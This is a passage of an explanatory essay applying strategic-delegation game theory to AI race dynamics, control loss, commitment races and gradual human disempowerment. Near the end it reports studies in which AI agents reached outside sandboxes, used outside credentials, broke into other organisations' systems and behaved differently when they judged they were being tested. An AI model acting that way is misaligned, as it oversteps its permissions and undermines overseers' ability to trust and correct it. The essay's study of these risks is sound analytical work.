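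The researchers constructed these worst cases on purpose. In randomly generated games, the principals did better on average as control or cooperation improved. The researchers also set aside how principals respond to each other's choice of agents, which is the main question in strategic delegation. On their scale, which runs from the lowest possible payoffs to the highest, the loss in the output market is 58%. Each owner gets 18 instead of a possible 25, on a range from 16 to 28.

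So Ash may remain in the race even if the counselor recommends an intent-aligned AI over the aggressive agent. If cutting tests is already each company's best reply, a faithful agent will cut them.

### Who pays for it

In the output market, customers gain more from aggressive managers than the owners lose. When both managers are undistorted, the owners together earn 50, in units of 1/900, and customers gain 50, measured as the difference between what they would have been willing to pay and what they do pay. When both managers are aggressive, the owners earn 36 and customers gain 72. That is 14 less for the owners and 22 more for customers, so society as a whole is better off by 8. With three layers of delegates, the owners earn 22 and customers gain 89.

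A government might be pleased with this outcome and would have reason to object if the two owners agreed to stop. The owners' counselors would still be right to call the outcome a loss, because they work for the owners.

In the race between Ash and Birch, the companies lose the same 14, but no customer gains it through a lower price. Their total speed rises from 1/3 to 2/5, so the risk rises by a fifth if it is proportional to speed. People who never bought anything from either company may bear part of that risk, and the companies' payoff formula leaves them out.

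Society would break even if each extra unit of speed benefited users by about 0.23 more than it harmed bystanders. That is nearly half of the 0.5 a company would earn from a unit of speed if there were no danger. Nobody has measured the benefit to users or the harm to bystanders for AI, and a serious accident could make the harm far larger than any gain from an earlier release. Even a counselor loyal only to Ash can't truthfully say that only the two companies would bear the losses.

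## Choosing a delegate when talks can break down

In the output market, two aggressive delegates cost each owner 28% of its profit, but both firms stayed in business. Negotiations can end worse, because if both delegates insist on a large share, their principals may get nothing.

### How a refusal wins a larger share

Suppose Ash and Birch could earn a profit of 100 by building a data center together, and neither could build it alone. If the two heads negotiate in person, they split the profit equally. Ash could instead send a delegate with instructions to demand 80 and accept nothing less. If Birch believes nobody can change those instructions in time, it must choose between 20 and nothing, so it takes 20. Like the buyer's agent in Schelling's house sale, the delegate succeeds because it cannot agree to other terms.

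Instructions don't always bind, since Ash's head might overrule the delegate at the last minute. Let q be the chance that an instruction binds. If only one side's instruction binds, that side gets 80 and the other gets 20. If neither binds, they split equally. If both bind, the demands add up to 160 and there is no deal.

If only Ash appoints such a delegate, Ash expects 50 + 30q and Birch expects 50 − 30q. If both appoint one, each side gets half of the profit on average whenever there is a deal. There is a deal unless both instructions bind, which happens with probability q², so each expects 50(1 − q²). With q at 0.5, the payoffs are these:

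| | Birch stays flexible | Birch appoints a delegate |
|---|---|---|
| Ash stays flexible | Ash 50, Birch 50 | Ash 35, Birch 65 |
| Ash appoints a delegate | Ash 65, Birch 35 | Ash 37.5, Birch 37.5 |

Whatever Birch does, Ash does better by appointing the delegate. The same is true for Birch, so both appoint delegates and end up with 37.5 each and a 25% chance of no deal.

If Birch has appointed a delegate, though, Ash gains only 2.5 by appointing one too. If failed talks would also cost each side more than 10, perhaps in wasted deposits, Ash should stay flexible when Birch has a delegate.

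A milder demand can do better if Ash moves first. Suppose Ash's delegate demands 65, and Birch's delegate could demand at most 80. Birch then expects 42.5 if it stays flexible and 41.25 if it appoints a delegate, so it stays flexible and Ash expects 57.5. But if Birch's delegate could demand all 100, Birch would appoint one, and Ash would expect less than 29. The counselor therefore needs to know the most the other side could credibly demand before choosing a demand for Ash's delegate.

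### When the instruction almost always binds

If Ash gives up the power to rewrite the instruction, an AI delegate could make q much higher. It doesn't get tired or worry about its career, and it may follow an instruction exactly.

| Chance that an instruction binds | Only Ash appoints: Ash expects | Only Birch appoints: Ash expects | Both appoint: each expects | Both appoint: chance of no deal |
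|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 57.5 | 42.5 | 46.9 | 6% |
| 0.5 | 65 | 35 | 37.5 | 25% |
| 0.6 | 68 | 32 | 32 | 36% |
| 0.75 | 72.5 | 27.5 | 21.9 | 56% |
| 1 | 80 | 20 | 0 | 100% |

Below 0.6, the counselor can recommend the delegate without knowing what Birch has done. Above 0.6, Ash does best by staying flexible if Birch has committed, so the advice depends on who commits first. More reliable commitment increases both the gain from committing first and the loss from wrongly believing that one has done so.

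If the counselor doesn't know whether Birch has already committed, it should recommend the delegate only if the chance that Birch has is below 0.6/q. With perfectly reliable instructions, that limit is 60%. If failed talks would cost each side another 100, for instance by starting a price war, the limit falls to 20%.

Two companies that cannot see each other's choices might each appoint a delegate with that probability, 0.6/q, since neither could then gain by changing its plan. For any q above 0.6, the chance that both appoint delegates and both instructions bind is then 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, and each company's expected payoff is 32. Making the delegates more reliable therefore doesn't change either company's expected payoff in this equilibrium.

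### Why large demands are hard to avoid

Vincent Crawford's *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982) was the first to analyze such tactics in a formal model. As Dutta's *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (2011) describes it, two negotiators announce their demands before either knows what it would cost to back down. If the demands clash, each privately learns its own cost, which is either zero or more than the whole prize, and decides whether to stick to its demand. Crawford found that when high costs are unlikely, every equilibrium carries some risk of no deal. The data-center example has the same surprising pattern, because a large demand is a good bet when the other side will probably back down.

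Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen (2008) let each commitment hold with a fixed probability, as in the example, but allowed the negotiators to choose how much to demand. According to Dutta, both then demand everything. The example explains why. If Birch's delegate demands all 100, Ash expects 50(1 − q) by staying flexible and 50(1 − q²) by demanding 100 too, which is more for any q between 0 and 1. A rival that leaves Ash nothing also gives Ash no reason to avoid a deadlock. (People are less extreme: in an experiment by Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, those who could commit mostly asked for about half.)

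Dutta shows that the risk of deadlock can disappear if backing down is costly but possible. In one version of the model, the cost can be anything from zero to more than the whole prize, and both sides learn it almost exactly before deciding whether to give way. A bigger demand then makes it harder for the other side to concede, so each negotiator has a reason to ask for less. If both face the same cost, they always reach agreement.

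Political leaders often face penalties of this kind, because voters may punish them for retreating. Dutta gives the example of Anna Hazare, an Indian campaigner who clashed with the government over an anti-corruption bill. At first, neither side knew how the public would react. Once large crowds rallied behind Hazare, everyone could see which side had more to lose by retreating, and the government backed down.

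An AI delegate with a fixed instruction is more like a negotiator in Crawford's model. Either Ash can change the instruction for almost nothing, or nobody can change it. Ash might reduce the risk of deadlock by letting the delegate settle for less if Ash pays a large penalty that Birch can see.

The example may also exaggerate what Ash loses in a deadlock, since real negotiators can often try again. In *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014), commitments wear off at random and negotiators can make new ones. This leads to a war of attrition, in which both sides hold out and agree late. Ash might lose only part of the 100 if a data center deal is delayed by a year, but in an arms race the weapons may be built before talks resume.

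At the other extreme, very weak commitments do little harm. Tatur finds in *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments* that as both sides' power to commit shrinks toward zero, outcomes approach a standard compromise, the Nash bargaining solution. In the data-center example, if instructions bind only a tenth of the time, each side still expects 49.5.

*Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* finds that when more than two parties bargain and all must agree, there is always an equilibrium that wastes some of what they could have shared. When a majority or supermajority is enough, every equilibrium is efficient. This is probably because the others can leave a stubborn delegate out. Ash's counselor should be more wary of a tough delegate if the other companies could sign without Ash.

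### Who decides what happens if talks fail?

A principal can let a delegate negotiate without letting it decide what to do if talks break down. Segendorff (1998) shows in *Essays on Bargaining and Delegation* that whether the delegate has this second power can determine whether negotiating is worthwhile.

In the model, two nations each divide one unit of resources between something that benefits only themselves, such as health care, and something that benefits both, such as cutting carbon emissions. Each principal gets

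x1 + x2 + θ ln(1 − x),

where x1 and x2 are the two nations' contributions to the shared good, x is the principal's own nation's contribution, and θ measures how much the principal cares about the private good. A principal acting alone contributes 1 − θ and ignores the benefit to the other nation. Both nations would therefore gain from an agreement to contribute more.

The table gives Segendorff's results when both principals have a θ of 0.2.

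| Arrangement | Delegate's θ | Each nation contributes | Each principal gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No negotiation | None | 0.80 | 1.278 |
| The principals negotiate in person | None | 0.90 | 1.340 |
| Delegates negotiate, but principals decide if talks fail | 0.28 | 0.86 | 1.327 |
| Delegates negotiate and also decide if talks fail | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.223 |

A delegate who cares little about emissions would cut them very little if talks failed. When the delegate has the authority to make that decision, a breakdown would be worse for the other side, so it agrees to contribute more to avoid one. Each principal therefore wants a delegate who cares less about emissions than the principal does. When both appoint such a delegate, they reach an agreement that leaves both worse off than if they had never negotiated.

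Limiting the delegates' authority preserves most of the benefit of negotiating, but each principal has an incentive to remove the limit. In a second essay, Segendorff lets the principals choose how much authority to delegate, and in equilibrium they delegate all of it.

Suppose Ash and Birch are negotiating over how much safety research each will do and share. Ash's counselor could suggest that both heads keep the decision about what happens if the talks fail, rather than delegate it. This is easier for Birch to accept than a demand that Ash choose Birch's negotiator, and it prevents an AI delegate from carrying out a threat that neither head would want to.

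### Leaders who are readier for war than their citizens

In *Political Bias and War* (2007), Jackson and Morelli ask when a country would choose a leader who is more willing to fight than its citizens. They define a leader's bias as the leader's share of the gains from war divided by the leader's share of what the country puts at risk. An unbiased leader has a bias of 1, while a general who would gain power from a victory might have a bias of 2.

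In one of their examples, two countries each have a wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning. War costs each country 10, and the winner takes 40 from the loser. Citizens on either side expect to lose 10 from a war, so they would pay up to 10 to avoid one.

A leader multiplies the expected spoils of 20 by the bias and compares the result with the expected losses of 30, so any leader with a bias above 1.5 will attack unless the other country pays. The leader values payments as highly as spoils, so the payment that keeps the peace is 20 − 30/bias, which is 5 for a bias of 2. The next table gives the results for citizens if each country can choose a bias of 1 or 2.

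| | Country 2's leader is unbiased | Country 2's leader has a bias of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1's leader is unbiased | Both get 0 | Country 1 loses 5, country 2 gains 5 |
| Country 1's leader has a bias of 2 | Country 1 gains 5, country 2 loses 5 | War: both expect to lose 10 |

Each country wants the biased leader only if the other doesn't have one, as with the 80-demand delegates when instructions are reliable. A country that could choose first would pick a bias of 3, which extracts the full 10. A leader with a higher bias would want more than the other country would give up, and there would be a war.

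These results assume that both countries know the odds, that one can pay the other, and that the recipient can bind itself not to attack afterwards. Jackson and Morelli prove that, under these conditions, at least one country has a leader biased toward war in every peaceful equilibrium. Equilibria with war can also exist, in which both countries choose extreme leaders because each expects the other to, but Jackson and Morelli consider these less plausible. If neither country can pay the other, citizens do best with an unbiased leader.

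Uncertainty makes the biased leader more dangerous. Suppose country 1 chooses first, when it knows only that the winner will take either 40 or 60. A leader with a bias of 3 gains 10 if the prize is 40 but starts a war if it is 60. A leader with a bias of 2 gains 5 if the prize is 40 and 10 if it is 60, and avoids war in both cases. By this arithmetic, citizens prefer the more biased leader if they are over 80% sure that the prize is 40. They may knowingly accept almost a one-in-five chance of a war that nobody wants. Jackson and Morelli suggest that enforceable treaties can indirectly cause wars, because they let a country gain by choosing a hard-line leader.

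Payments can also backfire when the recipient can't commit to peace. In another of their examples, a payment of 10 would raise the recipient's chance of winning from a half to three quarters, so it would still attack. A payment of 8 would barely change the odds and would keep the peace. If Birch buys off Ash's delegate with chips, it may strengthen the company it is trying to restrain.

*Bargaining with a biased autocrat* extends the model to leaders who stay in power for a long time. In the extended model, a country that can choose its leader always chooses one biased toward war, and war sometimes comes only after a long delay. Neither result is evidence that voters reason this way. Ash's counselor needs to know whether Birch has anything to concede and whether Ash could credibly promise to stop once it received the concession. Unless both are true, a delegate more willing to fight than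 Ash will bring fights without winning concessions.

### Commitment races

In an online discussion of whether AI systems that faithfully represent people would be enough to protect them, the computer scientist David Duvenaud considered an arms race in which several states each had a highly capable AI diplomat. He asked whether the diplomats would end the race or enter "precommitment races" that still prevented a settlement. He also suggested that less sophisticated diplomats might refuse a complicated power-sharing deal for fear that their side would eventually lose its power. He is unsure of the answer and thinks it depends on whether collective problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together.

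Daniel Kokotajlo's *The "Commitment Races" problem* (2019) describes how such a race could start. Agents that choose only by expected consequences, ignoring how a situation came about, will threaten anyone who is likely to give in and will give in to any credible threat. Each therefore wants to commit before it learns what the other has committed to, even though it would commit more wisely if it waited and learned more.

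Agents can end up in conflict without being greedy. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each commit to punishing bullies but define a fair share slightly differently. When they meet years later, each mistakes the other's reasonable request for bullying, and they go to war. The data center talks could fail the same way. If Ash's delegate refuses anything under 55 because Ash owns the land, and Birch's refuses anything under 50, they can't make a deal, even though each head only wanted protection from exploitation.

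Critics replied that capable agents wouldn't reward early commitment. If Ash's delegate demands 80, Birch's could accept only 60% of the time. Ash would then expect 48, less than the 50 it could have had by asking for half, so it would have no reason to make the demand. Under this policy, Birch expects 12 instead of the 20 it would get by always accepting. The policy also fails to deter a delegate that locked in its demand without considering how Birch would respond. In that case, there is a 40% chance that both companies get nothing.

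Kokotajlo anticipated the objection that an AI system would be too clever to make such a foolish commitment. The pressure to commit comes early, perhaps before the system is wise enough to resist it. Costly fights are fairly rare among people, but an AI system might change its code on a whim and bind itself for life, which people can't do. Kokotajlo isn't certain that the problem is big. The Center on Long-Term Risk writes in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* that credible commitments might let AI systems cooperate where people couldn't, or might let several parties lock in incompatible demands.

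The data-center example suggests that the answer to Duvenaud's question depends on what smarter diplomats are better at. If they are mainly better at binding themselves, both sides do worse as q rises toward 0.6, and above that they may still face a 36% chance of no deal. If they are also better at seeing who has already committed, they will reach a deal, though it may be very unequal. The counselor should therefore ask whether Ash's delegate can check for an existing commitment before making its own.

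### Automated retaliation

A state could program a system to retaliate without waiting for a human decision. This is Schelling's commander "of known motivation" in software.

Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz (2025) tested the idea with survey experiments in *Out of the Loop*. Their respondents, who included members of the public and British members of parliament, considered a crisis involving nuclear threats. Automation made the threats more credible and respondents more willing to back down. Schwartz and Horowitz also call such systems extremely dangerous.

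The experiments support the first step of the argument for an aggressive delegate, since people seem to take a threat more seriously when nobody can call it off. But survey respondents can simply accept that a system is automated, whereas a real rival would have to verify it. The respondents also faced an automated threat from only one side. If both sides automate, the result could be the bottom row of the earlier table, with a catastrophe in place of a failed deal. If each side would lose 10,000 in that catastrophe, on the scale used for the data center, Ash should automate only if the chance that Birch has already done so is below 0.3%. Even that threshold doesn't account for false alarms.

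## Counting the cost of losing control over an AI delegate

A threat that nobody can call off is easier to believe, but it stands even if it turns out to be a mistake. An AI agent that runs Ash's program would have the same drawback. Before recommending one, the counselor has to estimate Ash's control loss, which is the share of its payoff that Ash can expect to lose because it can't correct or recall the agent. The estimate depends on what makes the agent aggressive.

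### Three kinds of aggressive AI delegate

People call three kinds of agent aggressive, and Ash stands to lose different things from each. An agent might want exactly what Ash wants but have to follow a harder rule, such as always running at a speed of 1/4. It might have different goals, such as beating Birch, and choose its speed to suit them. Or it might have Ash's goals and no special rule, but buy chips and release systems without waiting for anyone's approval.

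A harder rule is costly when circumstances change. Suppose the value of speed, a in the earlier formula, is equally likely to be 0.8 or 1.2, and both companies learn which before choosing their speeds. If Ash keeps control, it can expect about 0.0322. An agent stuck at a speed of 1/4 earns Ash less, 0.0313, because it can't slow down if a is 0.8. An agent that ignores a quarter of its costs can still adjust its speed, and it earns Ash 0.0357.

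An agent whose goals differ from Ash's lowers Ash's payoff when it acts on those goals in decisions that do nothing to make Birch back off. If Birch quit the race, Ash would want a speed of 1/4. The agent that ignores a quarter of its costs would choose 5/16, and Ash would lose about 6% of its payoff.

An agent that works without human checks may not change Birch's behavior. Ash gains because the agent doesn't have to wait for people, but it loses the chance to catch the agent's mistakes. Models of strategic delegation are about rules and goals, while much of the argument over AI is about human checks. Someone at Ash could easily use the strategic gain to justify removing those checks, but the justification holds only if removing them is what convinces Birch.

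### Giving up the power to recall

To make Birch slow down, Ash has to give up the power to soften the agent later, but Ash might need that power if the agent goes wrong.

Ash doesn't have to give up every power, though. Birch only needs to know that Ash can't slow the race. Ash could still keep ownership of whatever the program earns and the right to choose the next agent when this one's term ends. It could also let an outside inspector shut the agent down for breaking into other companies' systems. These powers reduce the loss of control without weakening the commitment much, as long as Ash can't use them as an excuse to slow down. If Ash could choose and dismiss the inspector, Birch would have good reason to doubt the commitment.

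### The one-ninth limit

By the earlier profit formula for the output market, an owner who sets α1 at 1 earns α2²/36. Choosing the delegate with the best α1 multiplies that payoff by 9/8, whatever the rival has done.

If the control loss is L, the owner earns 9/8 × (1 − L) times what it would have earned without the delegate. The owner therefore gains from delegating only if L is below 1/9, or about 11%. A loyal counselor should not recommend the delegate if L is higher.

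The same calculation gives different limits for the other examples.

| Situation | Without the delegate | With the best delegate | Highest acceptable control loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output market, two firms | 100 | 112.5 | 11% |
| Output market, three firms | 100 | 133 | 25% |
| Output market, five firms | 100 | 180 | 44% |
| Race for a prize, two equal companies | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0% |
| Race for a prize worth 1.5 to Ash and 1 to Birch | 0.54 | 0.5625 | 4% |
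| Data-center talks, instructions bind half the time, Birch stays flexible | 50 | 65 | 23% |
| The same talks, but Birch has appointed a delegate | 35 | 37.5 | 7% |

In the output market, the limits for three and five firms also stay the same whether or not the rivals delegate. With more competitors, it is rational to accept more control loss. With five firms, every counselor could honestly recommend a delegate expected to destroy two fifths of its principal's payoff. If all five principals took this advice, each would end up with about 16% of the payoff it would have had if nobody had delegated.

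These limits assume that the counselor has calculated the gain correctly. If Birch is only 53% likely to learn of the delegate in time, the best lone delegate's expected gain is roughly zero, so Ash shouldn't accept any loss of control in exchange.

To estimate L, the counselor can multiply the chance of each kind of failure by the share of the payoff it would destroy, then add the results. A 5% chance of losing the whole payoff and a 20% chance of losing a quarter of it give an L of 10%, just under the limit for two firms. The counselor should count only failures that Ash could have prevented or repaired by keeping control, because Ash's own managers would also make mistakes without the agent.

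Some failures could cost Ash more than the race is worth. Suppose the race is worth 10 to Ash and the rest of its business is worth 100. The delegate adds 1.25. If a failure would wipe out the whole company, Ash should refuse the delegate when the chance of failure exceeds about 1.1%. A counselor who looked only at the race might wrongly accept a 10% chance of failure.

### When small steps add up

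Ash may hand over control gradually. The agent might first buy the chips, then set the testing schedule, then choose release dates. Suppose each step has a control loss of 5% of whatever Ash has left, which is well below the limit. After ten steps, Ash keeps 0.95^10, or about 60%, of the original control.

The counselor could reply that each step also brings a gain. If every step really raised Ash's payoff by an eighth and Birch never responded, ten steps would nearly double it despite the control losses. But Birch will probably take the same steps. Suppose that two companies that both take a step merely keep pace with each other, while a company that refuses falls behind and loses a ninth of its payoff. (This leaves out what both lose by racing harder.)

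| Over ten steps | What Ash has left |
|---|---|
| Both companies refuse every step | 100% |
| Both companies accept every step | 60% |
| Only Ash refuses, and falls further behind each time | 31% |
| Only Ash refuses, but falls behind only once | 89% |

If lost ground compounds, Ash should keep accepting, even though both companies would be better off if neither did. If Ash falls behind only once, it does better by refusing the whole series, because three steps are enough to make it lose more than a ninth. Lost ground is more likely to compound if each AI system helps build the next one, and less likely to if customers switch easily to whichever product is better this year.

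The 60% also assumes that each step carries a separate risk. If the 5% is the chance that one particular model is untrustworthy, Ash might lose close to 5% in total by using that model for ten jobs. With ten different models, the loss would be closer to 40%.

Earlier steps can also make later ones harder to refuse. If the agent chooses the staff who review its work, Ash may no longer learn when to refuse. The counselor should therefore estimate the loss from the whole series of steps before Ash takes the first one.

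### Would well-advised people give up control?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity as a whole could lose control this way, without any AI system seizing power. The argument has six steps.

1. Economies, governments and other large systems currently serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep these systems on course deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and also because the systems need their work.
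3. If AI replaces human work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Trouble spreads between systems. A company that grows rich by replacing workers can spend the money on changing the law.
6. People could eventually lose the ability to influence what happens or even to meet their basic needs.

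In the United States, workers' pay has stayed at around 60% of the economy for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Kulveit and colleagues expect these shares to change if AI labor becomes a better substitute for human labor. They also expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to be at a significant disadvantage. They conclude that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions isn't enough to keep humans from losing control, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it.

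In an online discussion of the paper, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt disagreed, arguing that people would ask AI systems for advice if the systems were reliably loyal to them. If the AI warned them that a way of running a company or government would leave humans with no power, they would choose another. Greenblatt thinks the people who run organizations are too savvy to make the "crazily disempowering move" of putting an AI with its own mission in charge. They would not need to cooperate with one another, since each has a selfish reason to keep power. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* similarly objects that a few dozen people control the leading countries and AI companies, and that it is hard to see why they would compete themselves out of power while truthful assistants warned them of catastrophe.

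Greenblatt's argument works well against foolish decisions, but Greenblatt also says that coordination problems may be different. Ash and Birch have a coordination problem, and better advice doesn't remove the incentive to appoint an aggressive delegate. Duvenaud had a similar doubt about AI diplomats in an arms race.

Kulveit instead objected that chief executives and prime ministers often serve their institutions more than they direct them, so it isn't clear who would ask for the advice or act on it. An AI adviser can also be truthful without being a loyal counselor to the person asking. In Kulveit's example, the adviser tells someone that only massive government reform will prevent disempowerment, then declines to help because its overseers are loyal to the government.

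Another reply, apparently from the paper's co-author David Krueger, was that taking advice would be too slow. If AI systems can simulate a meeting in seconds, an organization that waits hours or weeks for people to decide won't survive. Greenblatt answered that people could let a loyal AI make all the decisions and still keep their power, because what matters is who ultimately gets to spend the profits.

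It helps Ash's counselor to separate control over speed from control over the winnings. A loyal AI that races at full speed but leaves the final use of the winnings to Ash would keep Ash competitive. It wouldn't by itself earn the extra eighth, because Birch would know that Ash could still slow it down. To earn the eighth too, Ash would have to give up control over speed while keeping control over the winnings. This arrangement is worth trying only if Ash's rights will still be enforceable after an agent has run the company's computers for two years.

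Greenblatt expects some people to keep control but doesn't think the typical person should find that reassuring. The people who keep control might include the head of Ash but not Ash's employees.

### Does safety cost something once or every time?

Krueger offers a simple model of the disagreement. Two teams of humans and AI systems, A and B, start with humans in charge. Each week, each team decides whether its humans should stay in charge, and the team with more power at the end of the week survives. A's humans tell their AI to make the team as powerful as possible. B's humans give the same instruction, on the condition that they stay in charge. Krueger predicts that A will survive, but that its humans will no longer be in charge.

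The model depends heavily on the rule that only one team survives. If both could survive, B's condition might slightly reduce its power without destroying it. Greenblatt questioned that rule and proposed a revised version in which A wants only that AI systems descended from its own have power, while B wants its humans to control as many resources as possible. B is equally likely to start anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead.

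If people already know how to make AI systems loyal, B's AI can gather power just as A's does and still let B's humans decide in the end how to use it. Keeping those humans alive and in charge uses a tiny fraction of B's resources, so B wins almost half the time.

If people don't yet know how to do this, B spends a month working on it, with a 50% chance of success. To win despite the delay, B must have started more than a month ahead, which happens in two cases out of six. B's humans therefore have a 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6 chance of winning and keeping control.

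Greenblatt regards that month as a one-time delay. Once B has AI systems that are trying to keep humans in power, those systems can help make their successors loyal too. Krueger expects a lasting disadvantage, because proving that an AI system is loyal takes time and money even when it is, and rivals who skip the proof will move faster. In the model, if B lost a month with every new generation of AI, three generations would use up even its largest possible lead.

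In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz sides with Krueger. He argues that at every level, people who hand over more control beat those who hand over less, so humans can lose control even if the AI systems never disobey or conspire. He also doubts that requiring human approval would help much, because a person who can't follow the decisions and only slows them down is likely to be replaced.

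Some of the slowdown from being careful recurs, because Anthropic tests new Claude models before release and can't simply reuse the last model's results. But this slowdown may be small, and it may shrink if AI systems take over the testing. Nobody has measured how much slower careful companies are, so the counselor shouldn't present either view as settled.

Krueger's model also predicts who survives, not what a loyal counselor should recommend. A's humans beat their rivals but lose what they were competing for. A counselor loyal to them would count that as a control loss of up to 100% and advise against handing over control. A team that followed this advice could still lose to one without such a counselor.

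Greenblatt's version shows that the limit on control loss depends heavily on the stakes. Suppose B skips the month of safety work, which gives it a half chance of winning, with a control loss of L if it does. B's humans can then expect (1 − L)/2, compared with 1/6 if they do the work. By this arithmetic, they should skip it unless L is above two thirds, which is six times the limit in the output market. A loyal counselor may therefore recommend a gamble that would otherwise be reckless when a rival is certain to race and the winner takes everything.

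Loyal AI systems could offer people such gambles openly. Krueger imagines one saying that it can build a successor that will win if aligned, but that has only a 90% chance of being aligned. If failure would cost the principal everything, the control loss is 10%, just under one ninth, so the principal could reasonably accept once. If the principal accepted ten such successors with independent risks, the chance that all of them were aligned would be 35%.

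### When the other side has a better AI

In *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, Kulveit gives another reason why loyal AI systems might not protect people. If every person had an AI representative, companies and governments would have them too, and could spend more on them. A large company can already hire better lawyers than most people. But its lawyers are human, so a clever person has some chance of outwitting them. Someone with a cheap AI model would have much less chance against a company running a far more powerful one.

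Companies could have an advantage even if all the models were equally good. A company's AI systems can share information and pursue one plan, while millions of personal ones work for people who want different things. Kulveit still thinks personal representatives would help somewhat, but expects people to need a state committed to keeping its citizens powerful. Kulveit also says researchers lack a good theory of how differences in intelligence affect what AI negotiators can achieve, so the size of the disadvantage is a guess.

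The same imbalance could exist inside Ash. If Ash spends heavily on the agent and little on the counselor, the counselor may not understand the agent's plans well enough to estimate the loss of control. Even a perfectly loyal counselor could then approve something it should have refused. A counselor that can't make the estimate should tell Ash that it can't.

### What tests of AI agents measure

Researchers have begun to measure how often AI agents exceed their authority. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) gave Claude models routine tasks in sandboxes, isolated environments that limit what an agent can reach. They had deliberately weakened the sandboxes and left something useful for the task outside. Recent models reached outside between a fifth and a third of the time, but went on to misbehave far less often than earlier models.

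The newest models do well by a stricter measure. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for an earlier model, Mythos 5 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

Agents have also affected real people during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs of a cybersecurity test by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The institute had turned internet access on, and the model ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. Serious cases look much rarer in a wider search. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other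 organizations' systems during tests that had mistakenly connected them to the internet. A scan of about 481 million transcripts, many from ordinary training and testing, found no others as serious.

Using any of these rates as the control loss would be a mistake, because they measure how often something happened in the test scenarios, not how much of a principal's payoff was lost. A rate of 3.1% therefore doesn't show that the loss is below one ninth. Suppose an agent carries out 1,000 tasks and oversteps in 31 of them. If each incident destroys 0.01% of what Ash has left, the total loss is 0.3%. If each destroys 1%, the total is 27%. The test doesn't show which is closer to the truth. Ordinary tasks are also less tempting than the test scenarios, so 31 incidents is probably too many.

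Models may also behave differently when they think someone is testing them. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that in 43% of audit transcripts, Mythos 5.2 seemed to treat the situation as a test and let that affect a choice it made, compared with 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little indication of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

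The risk also depends on human checks. O'Rahilly and Kaviani found that simple measures, such as explaining the sandbox's rules to the model, reduced how often models reached outside it by up to 96%. Anthropic has an automatic system that checks many agents' actions before they run. If Ash removed such checks to make its agent faster or its commitment more believable, it couldn't rely on results from agents that had them.

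An agent can also cause a large control loss without exceeding its authority. The agent stuck at a speed of 1/4 does exactly what Ash told it to do, so it would get a perfect score on a test of obedience. Ash still loses money because Ash can't change the instruction.

### Delegating one decision or all of them

The control loss also depends on how many decisions Ash hands over. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) proved that, under some technical assumptions, alignment must be near-perfect before a principal should be willing to let a delegate make whatever decision might come up. If the principal learned exactly what the delegate believes and wants, and then preferred one option to another, the delegate would have to prefer it too.

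An aggressive delegate with different goals fails this test by design, because its goals favor going faster than Ash would against the same rival. A counselor can therefore recommend it for the race but oppose giving it control of the rest of the company.

Herrmann and colleagues found that a misaligned delegate can still be worth using for particular decisions, if it knows more than the principal or has better options. In one of their examples, Alice can open a box that is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8. With no other information, Alice does best by opening it, for an average of 2. Bob has seen one of the values that isn't in the box. If Bob wanted what Alice wants, letting Bob decide would raise Alice's average to 2.33. But Bob's own payoff from opening the box is equally likely to be 4 higher or 3 lower than Alice's. Letting Bob decide therefore lowers Alice's average to 1.92, so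 Alice should keep the decision.

When Bob's payoff is 4 higher, Bob opens the box no matter what Bob has seen. An agent too eager to race could waste its knowledge in the same way. It might understand better than anyone at Ash that a release is dangerous and still go ahead.

No rival responds to Alice's choice of delegate in this example, so it leaves out the gain from making Birch slow down, which the counselor has to add separately. Herrmann and colleagues do allow for a delegate that faces different decisions than its principal would have faced. An AI agent might find profitable deals that Ash's managers would have missed, or get into high-stakes automated negotiations that they would have avoided.

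Trying the agent on small decisions first would give Ash some evidence about this, though Herrmann and colleagues note that trial and error is less useful when the stakes are high. If the counselor still favors an aggressive agent after that, it should recommend giving the agent control over Ash's speed for a fixed period, while people at Ash keep control of decisions about the agent's reviewers and successor.

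## Comparing the advice with what people and AI agents do

So far, the counselor has assumed that owners, managers and rivals respond as the formulas predict. Economists have tested this by paying students to run small imaginary firms. In newer experiments, people hand their decisions to AI agents.

### Owners who could offer a sales bonus

The experiment by Huck and colleagues met nearly all of the theory's conditions. They recruited 72 students in Berlin and paired each owner with a manager for the whole session. In each of 15 "years", owners chose between a contract that paid the manager for profit alone and one that added a sales bonus. Everyone in the market saw both owners' contracts before the managers chose how much to produce, and no owner could change a contract until the next year. In theory, both owners should offer the bonus.

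Few owners offered the bonus. When managers chose output four times a year, owners offered it 17.8% of the time against the same rival throughout and 16.1% of the time against a new rival each year. When managers chose output only once a year, against a new rival each year, owners offered it 26.7% of the time.

The table shows what an owner earned on average under each pair of contracts.

| | Theory | Same rival throughout | New rival each year | New rival, one output choice a year |
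|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither owner offers the bonus | 400 | 416 | 414 | 358 |
| Only this owner offers it | 450 | 293 | 332 | 343 |
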